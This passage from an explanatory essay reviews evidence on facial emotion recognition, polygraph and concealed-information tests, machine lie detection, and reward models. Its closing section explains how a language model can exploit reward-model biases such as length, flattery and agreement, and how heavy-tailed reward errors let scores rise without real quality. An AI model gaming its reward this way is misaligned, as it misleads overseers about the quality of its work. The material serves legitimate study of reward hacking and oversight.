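*Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) argues that psychologists have long confused agreement among observers with accuracy. Posed photographs can show how observers respond to a face, but not whether they are right about what the person felt, because the person was following instructions. Agreement is also easy to get, since people agree even about emoticons. Dawel and colleagues had observers rate the four most used sets of photographs for genuineness. On average across the sets, 68% of the angry faces, 72% of the disgusted ones and 60% of the fearful ones were rated as fake, compared with 7% of the happy ones. How genuine a face looks would therefore be a confounder, because a network trained on such pictures could use it to help separate happiness from the other emotions.

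*Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* (Küster, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) reports that commercial programs typically classified 70–90% of standard posed expressions correctly. But when people reacted spontaneously to emotional pictures, two such programs did barely better than chance at telling pleasant reactions from unpleasant ones. Those programs are now old, and one might expect training on web images to have fixed the problem.

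Popular collections of face images used for emotion recognition still contain posed expressions. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) judged 46.5% of 381 images from AffectNet and 35.3% of 380 from RAF-DB to be posed. These figures do not estimate the share of posed images in either full collection, because the samples drew equally from each emotion category, while happy faces predominate in both collections. Emotion recognition infers feelings from expressions, and the audit likewise had to infer posing from indirect signs, such as a famous actor, a plain background, or studio lighting combined with a direct gaze. It also counted a smile as posed if the cheeks stayed down, which is a doubtful test because people can raise their cheeks on purpose.

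Khan and Stinson then ran two networks, one trained on each collection, on photographs that annotators had labelled by apparent race. Among the sampled white faces that the networks had given a negative label such as anger or sadness, 23.4% were smiling, compared with 33% of Black faces, 35.2% of Indian faces and 37.7% of Southeast Asian faces. Neutral faces made up 32.7% of the negative labels for white faces and 51.2% for Black faces, a wider gap than for smiling faces. These percentages are shares of the negative labels, not error rates for smiling people, so they would also rise if one group smiled more in the photographs. They are still worrying, because labelling a smiling face as angry is usually wrong even as a description of the face.

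### How often a feeling shows

A network that reproduced its annotators' labels perfectly could still be useful if facial expressions closely matched feelings. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but that expressions of the same emotion vary greatly across cultures, situations, and people in the same situation. People also scowl when they are concentrating or confused.

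*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies that had recorded both emotions and facial expressions. Its abstract reports an average correlation of 0.30 between an emotion and its predicted expression. The expression appeared in 23% of episodes, or 13% when only complete expressions were counted. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) summarises the data as 131 effect sizes from 76 studies with 4,487 participants, and gives almost the same results, 0.31 and about 22%. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

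Durán and Fernández-Dols take this to mean that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with the expected facial expressions. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published reply, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and argues that it would have been larger if the analysis had not excluded some studies, including those that compared the same person at different times.

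Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.3 is respectable evidence that emotions affect faces. But it also means that the strength of an expression accounts for about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in the strength of the feeling, so an expression is a poor basis for judging what a particular person feels.

Le Mau and colleagues, whose team included Barrett, looked at the problem from another side, using 604 photographs of professional actors. A photographer had given the actors detailed scenarios, such as a biker who walks out of a bar as a man in a Porsche backs into his gleaming Harley. Readers rated which emotions each scenario would evoke, and trained coders recorded which facial movements the actor made. (The coders had to do this by eye because software systematically miscoded some movements.) For each photograph the researchers computed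 a match score:

*m* = 2 × movements in common ÷ (movements in the pose + movements in the expected expression)

If the expected face for anger has four movements and an actor makes three, two of which are expected, *m* is 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. For most emotions the median score was below 0.4. Actors scowled in about 30% of their portrayals of anger, and half of their scowls came from scenarios with another emotional meaning. Since 128 of the 604 scenarios counted as angry, actors must have scowled in roughly 8% of the others. A scowl was therefore a clue to anger, but someone who relied on it would have missed 70% of the angry scenarios and been wrong about half of the scowls.

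The study did not measure what the actors felt. Its standard was what readers thought a written scene would make a person feel. It is therefore better evidence about how skilled performers convey emotion than about emotion itself, but it counts against the idea that a convincing angry face looks like the textbook scowl.

### What the defenders can explain

*Basic emotion theory*, associated with the American psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that a few emotions evolved with characteristic facial movements. Its modern defenders expect these movements to vary around a prototype, so they don't expect everyone to scowl whenever angry. They attribute larger departures to influences that act on the face separately from the emotion, such as deliberate control, cultural "accents", differences in facial muscles and *display rules*, which are norms about showing feelings around other people. The theory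 can therefore accommodate an employee who smiles at a boss she is furious with.

Some neurological evidence supports this. Dawel and colleagues describe patients with brain damage who can smile when asked but do not smile at something pleasant, and others with the reverse problem. Emotion and deliberate control apparently affect the face through separate pathways, which work together in most people. So emotion can cause an expression, as the theory requires, but deliberate control can also produce or suppress that expression.

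Defenders also point to similarities across cultures. Dacher Keltner, Alan Cowen and two co-authors argued in 2019 that people have more than twenty distinct expressions, compared with Ekman's original six. Part of the evidence is a study of five cultures by Cordaro, Keltner and colleagues, who described a shared core pattern for each of 22 emotions. Participants heard one-line stories that named the feeling, for example that a cousin had just died and they felt very sad, and then made the face. This is good evidence that people in those cultures share an idea of what a sad face looks like, which may help them communicate, but it doesn't show how often sad people make that face without being asked.

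Even if basic emotion theory is entirely correct, it is of limited help to an overseer with a camera. The theory's best explanation for the scattered results is display rules. To correct for a display rule, she has to know who else is in the room, what the local norms are and what the person stands to lose by looking angry. Software that analyzes only the face has none of that information, so she has reason to want more than a detector.

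Narrow uses of emotion recognition are easier to defend. Küster and colleagues point out that a company predicting which product a shopper will choose may not care whether a smile reflects joy or politeness, if the prediction is right. The company is like the psychologist who predicts sweaty palms without making any claim about anxiety, and its accuracy figure, like hers, applies to the people and circumstances in which it was checked. Küster and colleagues add that it is still an open question how well expressions measured this way predict real purchases. Khan and Stinson suggest a different restriction, to expressions that people make deliberately to communicate. The user then wants to know about the display itself, so observers' labels are a sensible target.

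### One system put through a checklist

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, offer a checklist for deciding whether a computed score measures the concept it is named after. They wrote it for text, where researchers often compute how far apart two documents are and call the result "novelty" or "creativity". Of 17 influential papers they reviewed, only one had clearly compared its score with an independent measure of the same concept, and none had ruled out that the score was tracking something irrelevant. With some changes, the checklist also works for scores computed from faces, such as when a company wants to run EmpathicInsight-Face on video calls to find angry customers.

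The company should first define the construct, which could be the anger that experts see in a customer's face or the anger that the customer feels. It should also list the nuisances, which are features that could change the score without any change in the construct. For both definitions, these include age, skin colour, lighting and the shape of the resting face. The company also needs agreed examples of high, low and borderline cases.

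It should then design the measurement to reduce the influence of the nuisances. *The Proxy Presumption* suggests scoring the difference from a neutral baseline:

anger score = *f*(observed) − *f*(baseline)

For text, the baseline is the same passage rewritten to remove the construct. For a customer's expression, it could be the same person's face at rest, so that naturally low brows don't count as anger. This requires knowing when the customer is calm, which is itself a small ground-truth problem.

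The first of five checks is *stability*, meaning that the score should barely change when someone crops the picture differently or swaps in a similar image encoder (the part of the system that turns pixels into numbers). The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, where 0.75 or more counts as good. EmpathicInsight-Face could pass this check and still consistently measure the wrong thing.

*Convergent validity* is agreement with an independent measure of the same construct. If the construct is what experts see, the network does as well as another expert, but this is limited evidence because the experts agree only modestly with one another. If the construct is felt anger, generated faces can't provide the evidence. The company would need real people who reported their feelings, preferably in private, along with other measures such as bodily arousal. Self-reports can also be biased, so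 the company would have to combine partial clues, much as the psychologist does with anxiety.

*The Proxy Presumption* gives most weight to checking whether the nuisances alone can predict the score, and whether the score adds anything to them in predicting an outside label. Its own trial used a score for gratitude in short written comments. Features meant to capture topic explained 78% of the variation in that score. Adding the score to the nuisance features raised the AUROC for human-labelled gratitude from 0.966 to 0.983, so the score did add some information. The 78% is hard to interpret because the topic features came from word counts, and a word like "thanks" is itself evidence of gratitude. A clearer error was that the system took a sarcastic "thank you", followed directly by an insult, as genuine.

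The equivalent check for faces is to measure how much of the anger score depends on age, skin colour and lighting. Schuhmann and colleagues balanced their generated faces by age, gender and ethnicity, which makes the check easy to run. Balanced data does not guarantee that a network will pass, because it can respond differently to two groups that appear equally often.

The fourth check compares *known groups*. Customers the company has just charged twice should score higher than customers calling to change an address. Generated faces can be compared only by whether the prompt specified anger. The fifth check tests *prediction*, meaning whether a high score helps predict complaints or cancellations once the reason for the call is known. This check should include a control outcome that anger cannot plausibly affect, such as the price of the customer's webcam, which the score should not predict.

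EmpathicInsight-Face has some support as a measure of what trained observers would say about a still face. The generated faces provide no evidence that it measures felt anger, and a higher score on that benchmark would not provide any.

### Adding voice, words and the situation

Developers can give the system other signals besides the face. Tone of voice can help, but like a scowl, it can come from anger or from wanting to seem angry. A network trained on observers' labels to combine face and voice has a better signal, but it is still learning to predict those labels.

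Unlike a facial expression, a description of the situation can include the emotion's cause, and it strongly influences observers' judgments. Le Mau and colleagues asked people to rate the emotion in an actor's face shown together with its scenario. These ratings had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scenario alone and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. The scenario was the stronger influence for every emotion except anger. A system that reads the situation may therefore match human judgments much more closely than one that reads only the face. But the observers were also guessing, largely from the scenario, so closer agreement with them does not by itself show that the system is better at detecting what people feel.

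Language models that accept images are the most interesting case because they can use a situation that no emotion dataset contains. Schuhmann and colleagues tested several, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that on average they were not reliably better than random guessing at matching the annotators. Some refused to answer or returned nothing usable. Those models are from 2024 and 2025 and saw still faces with no context, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do with a whole conversation. Georgiou and colleagues describe newer systems that describe expressions in their own words and give reasons. The reasons are welcome, but a model could produce fluent ones from the many explanations of anger in its training text.

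A better test is to hold the face fixed and change a cause. Suppose the biker outside the bar learns that the Harley under the Porsche belongs to someone else. A system that models anger as a state should lower its estimate of his anger, even though the scowl in the photograph is the same. It should also change its prediction of what he will do next and infer that an offer to pay for repairs would now matter less to him. A system that handled many unusual variations like this would be doing something no scowl detector can do. A present-day language model might well manage it.

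The system could still be wrong about the biker. It can use general knowledge about anger to estimate what a typical person would feel, but Dawel and colleagues point out that people react differently to the same situation. The biker may have hated that motorcycle. To find out, someone would have to compare the system's estimates with independent evidence about him and people like him, the same check the face-reading software needed.

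## Lie detection in people and the problem of rare cases

Researchers rarely have independent evidence of what somebody feels, but they can often set up experiments in which they know whether somebody is lying. For example, they ask one volunteer to commit a mock theft and deny it, and ask another, who has stolen nothing, to deny it too. Psychologists have tested the polygraph this way for decades, so lie detection has a large set of measured error rates, which emotion recognition mostly lacks.

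### From a lie to a chart

A polygraph examiner puts a blood-pressure cuff on a person's upper arm, electrodes on the fingers or palm to measure how well the skin conducts electricity (sweat makes it conduct better), and bands around the chest and abdomen to follow breathing. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of US scientists, describes the usual reasoning as a chain:

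lie → fear or other arousal → bodily response → chart → verdict

People's physical reactions vary, so a strong response means little on its own. Examiners therefore compare the same person's responses to different questions. In a *comparison question test*, some questions concern the matter under investigation, such as whether the person took a file home yesterday. Others concern vague old misdeeds, such as whether, before turning 18, the person ever stole from someone who trusted them. Examiners expect almost everyone to lie, or at least worry, about the old misdeeds. An innocent person should therefore react at least as strongly to those questions as to the one about the file, while a guilty person should react more strongly to the one about the file.

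The step from lying to fear is the weakest. The National Research Council points out that a loyal weapons scientist may react more to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about taking things that weren't hers, because the first question is more threatening. Someone who has been falsely accused before might do the same, and so might an innocent witness who has to recall a violent crime. There is also no good evidence that lying has the same psychological significance for everyone.

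Fear affects people's bodies in different ways. Different measures of arousal correlate only weakly with one another, and in some tasks a person's heart rate falls as skin conductance rises. The polygraph records these changes accurately enough, but so many things affect skin conductance that a rise is hard to trace to any one cause. People can also deliberately alter the responses the polygraph measures, so results from untrained volunteers may not hold for spies.

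The examiner's judgment is another source of error. In a 1981 experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, six experienced interpreters read charts from 30 people, half of them guilty of a mock crime, and rated their confidence in each person's guilt on an eight-category scale. If all six had used the same cutoff on that scale to judge someone guilty, the false positive rate would have been 27% for the most cautious interpreter and 76% for the most suspicious.

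Polygraph specialists have theories about why liars react, such as that the urge to tell the truth conflicts with the need to deny it, or that people learn in childhood to associate lying with punishment. But these theories also predict strong reactions from some truthful people, and the National Research Council concluded that the field had not developed and tested theories of what produces the responses. By contrast, engineers know how different materials absorb X-rays, so they can predict whether an airport scanner will reveal a knife packed in a way nobody has tried before. A polygraph examiner has no comparable basis for predicting how the test will work on a new kind of person, and has to hope that the person resembles the volunteers.

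### How accurate the polygraph is

The National Research Council found 57 polygraph studies from which it could estimate accuracy, although most of the relevant research was below the standard that US science agencies normally require for funding. The median AUROC, which the council calls the "accuracy index", was 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory results (3,099 examinations) and 0.89 across seven sets from real case files. The council concluded that the polygraph separates lies from truth well above chance but well below perfection when the questions concern a specific incident and the people tested have not been trained to beat it.

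Results varied widely around the medians. Among studies that set the threshold to give a false positive rate of about 10%, the detection rate ranged from 43% to 100%. The committee looked for an explanation in the type of test, study quality, funding source and date, but mostly failed to find one, as one would expect if nobody knew which conditions mattered.

The figure from real cases is probably too high. Researchers often have to rely on confessions to establish who was guilty. An examiner who sees a failed test may press for a confession, which then counts as proof that the test was right. A liar who passes may never appear in the data. Examiners also usually know something about the evidence against the suspect before they start. Laboratory studies avoid these problems, but their volunteers are often students who have little to lose. Medical tests, too, usually perform worse in general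 use than in their first trials.

### Ten spies among ten thousand

US agencies also use the polygraph to screen employees when there is no particular crime to ask about. The National Research Council imagined screening with a test that had an AUROC of 0.90, which is better than it expected from the polygraph in practice. It imagined giving the test to 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty.

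| People tested | Detection rate | Guilty people flagged | Guilty people missed | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, 10 spies | 80% | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Employees, 10 spies | 20% | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |
| Suspects, 5,000 guilty | 80% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 83% |
| Suspects, 5,000 guilty | 20% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 19 | 98% |

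The agency can catch most of the spies only if it also casts suspicion on about 1,600 loyal employees. If it spares nearly all the loyal employees, it will miss most of the spies. Police would learn a great deal from the same test if half their suspects were guilty.

A failed test is equally strong evidence in both groups. At the threshold that catches 80% of the guilty, the false positive rate is 16%, so failing multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.80 ÷ 0.16 = 5. If a suspect's odds of guilt were even before the test, they become 5 to 1. If an employee's odds were 1 to 999, they become 5 to 999, and she is still almost certainly loyal. For a flagged employee to have even odds of being a spy, a test that catches 80% of spies would need a false positive rate of 0.08%, which is 1/200 of the 16% in this example. The same arithmetic would apply to a lie detector that reads an AI model's activations,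 if the model rarely lied.

The usual measure of accuracy, the percentage of correct verdicts, hides the problem. The stricter threshold classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate follow-up test. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so the agency would have to investigate 1,606 people by ordinary means to find eight spies. That might be worth doing if the spies were dangerous enough and the investigations were cheap, but a failed polygraph is a poor reason to think that any particular one of the 1,606 is a spy.

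In a real programme at the US Department of Energy's weapons laboratories, 85 of the first 2,000 employees tested needed further testing because of their charts. All 85 admitted to minor infractions, such as "pillow talk", and examiners then cleared them. Some officials took the admissions as evidence that the test was highly accurate. But the committee heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one minor infraction, so any 85 employees might have made similar admissions if pressed. The officials had also changed what they were trying to detect. If the target was serious espionage, all 85 results were false positives, assuming none of those employees was hiding something worse. If the target was any infraction, the test had probably missed a great many people who passed.

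Defenders of screening can reply that admissions are valuable however the examiner gets them. In one experiment, researchers gave students advance information about a classroom test and later asked whether they had received it. Of the 20 students connected to a fake lie detector, 13 admitted it, compared with one of the 20 questioned without the machine. A polygraph may well deter spies and produce confessions in the same way. That makes it useful to an agency, but the benefit depends on what people believe about the machine, so a convincing fake would provide it too.

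### Asking what only the culprit knows

In 1959 the American psychologist David Lykken proposed a different kind of polygraph test, now called the *concealed information test*. It looks for signs that a suspect recognises details of the crime. *Trial by Polygraph* (2002) gives the example of a thief who breaks into a bank's safe at two in the morning, takes $1.2 million in six bags, leaves a chewing-gum wrapper behind and drives off in a stolen red Honda. An examiner could ask about details such as the hour, the number of bags and the colour of the car, and read out five possible answers to each question. People tend to react to things that are significant to them, much as they notice their own name across a noisy room, so the thief should react most strongly to the right answers.

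To an innocent person who knows nothing about the burglary, the right answer is just one of five. The chance that she reacts most strongly to it on all six questions is

(1/5)⁶ = 1/15,625

or about 0.006%. She may be terrified, but the fear should affect her response to all five answers to a question about equally. The examiner doesn't need to know how frightened she is, or why bodies respond to recognition at all. The limit on false positives comes from the way the examiner wrote the questions.

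The test has no similar guarantee of catching the thief, who may not have noticed the wrapper. Suppose that on each question he has a 0.8 probability of reacting most strongly to the right answer. If the examiner requires six out of six, the detection rate is only 26%. Accepting five or more raises the detection rate to 66% and the false positive rate to 0.16%. Accepting four or more raises them to 90% and 1.7%. The 0.8 is invented, and in practice the examiner would have to estimate the detection rate from experiments.

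The limit on false positives also depends on the answers to each question seeming equally plausible to innocent people. *It's a match!?* gives the example of a question about whether a bank robber fled by train, bike, taxi, car or bus. Many people would guess the correct answer, car. If innocent people had a one-in-two chance of reacting most to the right answer on each of six questions, 1 in 64 would match on all of them. The questions also have to be independent. Both the make and the colour of the getaway car may stand out to an innocent suspect who owns a red Honda. The National Research Council gives the similar case of a murder with a revolver, where a suspect who illegally owns a different gun might react to any question about handguns.

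Details of the crime can also reach innocent people through a newspaper or a careless police interview, and a witness may recognise every detail because she was there. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019) stresses that the test aims to detect memory of the crime, not deception, so the investigator still has to find out how the suspect came to know. The examiner therefore needs a good account of who could have learned what. This is far less than a state model of lying, and police can check much of it by asking what they have released and to whom.

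Police cannot use the test when they don't know the details themselves, when the details are public, or when the suspect had an innocent reason to know them. Its false positive rate could be low enough to screen employees for spies, even if only ten in ten thousand were spies, but an examiner cannot write questions about a theft that may never have happened. The lack of a specific event to ask about also makes screening for spies hard in the first place.

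In laboratory studies, the concealed information test had a median AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for comparison question tests, but the difference was not statistically significant. The better argument for the concealed information test is that its false positives are easier to predict. Japanese police carry out about 5,000 of these examinations a year, according to *Validity of the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test in a Prison Sample*, but studies of how well the test works on real suspects are still rare. Matsuda, Nittono and Allen (2012) report in *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* that even in Japan its weight as evidence in court is limited.

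### Judging by manner

Most people who have to decide whether someone is lying can only watch and listen. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) puts human accuracy at about 54%, barely better than guessing. Researchers usually cite the same figure from a 2006 analysis by Bond and DePaulo. An earlier review by DePaulo and others found that nearly three quarters of 158 possible cues were unrelated to lying, and most of the rest were only weakly related. People in many countries believe that liars look away, fidget and seem nervous. What people say is a better guide than how they look, since liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more. Methods based on these verbal cues sometimes reach about 70% accuracy.

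The *lens model*, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study judgment under uncertainty, helps to explain why people do so badly. *The Brunswik Lens Model* (Blackhurst, Warmelink and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hartwig and Bond applied it to lying. Each cue, such as averted eyes, has a *validity*, which is how strongly it is associated with lying, and a *utilisation*, which is how strongly it leads a judge to suspect a lie. A judge may do badly because she relies on cues with no validity, as many people do with averted eyes. She may also do badly when she relies on valid cues, because even those are weak.

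If wrong beliefs were the main problem, people with better beliefs should catch more lies. Bogaard and colleagues asked 246 people which of 17 verbal cues go with lying, then had each person judge eight statements about bad experiences, half of them invented. On average, participants were right about only 5.5 of the cues. Those who knew more gave slightly higher credibility ratings to true statements (a correlation of 0.14), but their knowledge had no detectable relation to how they rated the invented ones (0.01). Whether they watched a video, listened to a recording or read a transcript also made no significant difference. Since hardly anyone knew most of the cues, the study doesn't rule out a benefit from thorough training, but it suggests that correcting a few myths about shifty eyes would not make people good at detecting lies.

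The lens model also shows how a detector can repeatedly misjudge the same people. Some autistic people avoid eye contact and fidget whether or not they are lying, and Blackhurst and colleagues warn that a police officer or jury could mistake this for deceit. They also note that there is little research on how autistic adults behave when they lie, so nobody yet knows which cues would be valid for them.

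Stigma may have a similar effect on the polygraph. The National Research Council describes experiments in which members of stigmatised groups, including African Americans, showed stronger cardiovascular signs of threat during difficult tasks, particularly where negative stereotypes about their group were likely to come up. Those experiments did not involve lying, so applying them to the polygraph is only an inference, though a plausible one. If it is right, repeating the test will not help much. Repetition averages out random errors, but a person whose blood pressure rises because she expects the examiner to distrust her will probably respond the same way next time.

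### Handing the job to software

A machine might notice signs of lying that people miss. In iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded trial in the late 2010s, an animated border guard questioned travellers over a webcam while software analysed their faces for signs of deceit. Such a system can work only if liars' faces have something in common that truthful travellers' faces lack, and the evidence for that is thin. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) discusses a system for remote job interviews that was trained to detect lies from facial movements and pulse. It achieved high accuracy, but on only four participants, so the network could have learned a few of their individual habits. Andrews and colleagues object that researchers in this field treat accuracy as proof that the face reveals a hidden trait.

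More data would help only if the labels were right. *Experimental economics for machine learning* (Bershadskyy, Dinges and colleagues, 2024) examines six collections of recordings that developers use to train lie detectors. In three of them, the researchers had no objective knowledge of who was lying. One of those three was courtroom footage, the only collection in which people stood to gain from the content of the lie itself. In the remaining three collections, the researchers knew the truth, but the speakers had no incentive to lie.

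In an experiment by Bershadskyy and colleagues, each participant rolled a die in view of one camera, then reported the number to an experimenter through another. Participants earned the number they reported in euros, except that a six earned nothing, so anyone who rolled a six had a good reason to lie. A network trained on the videos was right 67% of the time. That is better than most people do, but it would be of little use at a border. Suppose it caught 67% of liars and cleared 67% of truthful travellers, and one traveller in a thousand was lying. Out of 10,000 travellers, it would flag about seven liars and 3,300 people who had told the truth.

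Text is more promising because verbal cues are stronger, and some researchers think that all kinds of deceptive writing share features. *Domain-independent deception* (Verma, Dershowitz and colleagues, 2025) defends this view against critics who hold that no feature of language marks deception in general. The researchers collected real examples of fake news, job scams, phishing emails, false political statements and fake product reviews, along with honest texts of each kind. Seventeen features, including common words such as "of" and "the" and the use of modal verbs, helped to identify deception in all five. They also trained 100 networks on the five kinds together. Networks that did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, with positive correlations for nine of the ten pairs, five of them statistically significant. Verma and colleagues take this as strong support for universal signals.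 It gives some support, but networks whose training simply went better might also do better on every kind.

Verma and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they trained networks on one kind of deception and tried them on another. Of the 20 combinations, ten beat a coin flip and eight did worse. Networks trained on fake news beat it on all four other kinds, perhaps because that collection was larger. But a coin flip is a weak baseline for F1, the score they used, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. If half the texts are deceptive, a coin flip scores 0.50, while a program that calls every text deceptive scores 0.67. The results fit their conclusion that some signals are shared and others are specific to one kind of deception, but they don't yet provide a detector that anyone could safely use in a new setting.

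In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), language models were right in 54.6% of 39,200 judgments, almost exactly the human figure, even though they were trained on a great deal of writing about lying. Four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, judged 700 statements, half of them lies, from hotel reviews, trials, interviews about cheating and opinions of friends. The researchers told the models to apply one of seven theories of deception, and in half of the runs also supplied passages from the scientific literature on it. The passages made no difference to accuracy.

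The choice of theory affected how suspicious the models were much more than it affected their average accuracy. With one theory they called 32% of statements true, and with another 88%, while average accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%. In effect, the theory moved the threshold for calling a statement true without giving the models new information about the speaker. Results also depended on the material, and on one set of cheating interviews, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory. Newer models may do better, but a short statement from a stranger may contain little evidence of whether it is true. Levine's own theory is that the best ways to detect a lie are outside evidence and a confession, and the models had neither.

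## Reward models and the gap between approved work and good work

A language model in training gets many thousands of attempts at the reward model that scores it, whereas people rarely get to practise on a polygraph before a test that matters. If the reward model gives high scores for features that don't make the work good, the language model can learn to produce those features.

### Learning from pairs of answers

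A reward model *r* learns to score answers from pairs in which a rater, human or AI, has picked the better answer to the same question. In the standard formula, set out in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

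The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores. Training adjusts the network until the choices that raters made get high probabilities.

Developers can then use the scores in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning*, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

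The underlying state is the quality of the answer, but the formula includes only raters' choices. A reward model that fitted the data perfectly would measure how answers come across to raters. Similarly, a test that always matched the judgment of Cronbach and Meehl's psychiatrist might measure only how patients come across to psychiatrists.

Suppose longer answers win 60% of comparisons because they tend to contain more information. A reward model that measured only length could match that rate by scoring the longer answer 0.41 points higher, since σ(0.41) is 0.60. Counting words is far easier than working out whether the extra sentences are informative. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among preferred answers in the datasets developers use. A reward model can learn to favor confidence and agreement with the user in the same way. A rater who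 can't check a medical answer may judge it by how confident it sounds, and one who already holds an opinion may prefer the answer that shares it.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with human judges on length, structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery, and found that the models favoured these features in ways that people did not. The researchers reduced the problem by adding training pairs built to contrast in one of the features. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a related method that trains on ties, which are pairs that should get equal scores. Both methods teach the network what happens to quality when only a feature such as length changes, which ordinary comparisons seldom show.

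Correcting a reward model's bias toward one feature may not be enough, because several features carry some information about quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting for length can shift training pressure to other features, most likely agreement and expressed confidence. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), even state-of-the-art reward models favour agreement and overconfidence, and some favour the writing style of particular AI models. Newer benchmarks test for such biases directly. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses one in which the better answer of each pair has the plainer style, so a reward model that judges by style picks the wrong answer.

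### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. *Goodhart's law* is now better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

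*Regressional Goodhart* happens because anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball coach picks players by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better than average but unlikely to be the best.

In *extremal Goodhart*, selecting for a high proxy score leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. For example, longer answers may be better throughout a reward model's training data, where the longest is one page. The reward model then scores a ten-page answer even higher, although readers don't want an answer that long.

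*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering the register, but the students learn nothing from the change.

*Adversarial Goodhart* involves another agent with its own goals. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

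### An answer that scores 4

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let an answer's score be its quality plus an error, where both follow bell curves with mean 0 and the same variance, and neither affects the other. If an answer scores 4, its expected quality is 2. Quality and error have identical distributions, so there is no reason to credit either with more of the 4 than the other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for means of zero is

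expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the variance of the error were three times that of quality, an answer scoring 4 would have an expected quality of 1. The score overstates quality, but an answer with a higher score is still better on average. An overseer who knows the two variances can correct for the overstatement and keep selecting answers by score.

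That reassurance depends on how often very large errors occur. Under a bell curve, they are extremely rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as is common for quantities like city sizes. Suppose quality still follows a bell curve with variance 1, but the chance of an error greater than *x* is 1/*x*³ for every *x* above 1. The table compares the average quality of answers that pass a threshold under the two kinds of error.

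| Answers kept | Average quality, bell-curve error | Average quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Score above 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Score above 30 | 15.0 | 0.1 |

With the heavy-tailed error, raising the threshold from 4 to 30 removes nearly all the benefit of selecting. Answer quality follows a bell curve, so an answer practically never scores above 30 by being good, while an error above 30 happens about once in 27,000 answers. The answers that pass are therefore almost all ordinary ones with a very large error.

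Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more generally that the expected quality of the selected answers can approach the average for all answers as the threshold rises. This happens if quality and error are independent and error has a heavy tail, while quality has a sufficiently lighter one. If the tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead grows without bound.

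The result also weakens a common safeguard. Developers often penalise a language model for moving far from its original behaviour, because they assume the reward model is most reliable there. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors, a language model can get an arbitrarily high average score while hardly departing from its original behaviour and becoming no more useful. For example, if one answer in a thousand scored a million, it would raise the average score by a thousand, even if the other 999 answers stayed the same.

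They also tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed, so this extreme case may not describe existing systems. Their proof assumes that quality and error are independent, which they think is false in practice. Errors that grow as answers get worse could do more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a *strong* one, where it does harm. Which one applies again depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

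### Curves that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues measured the harm in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

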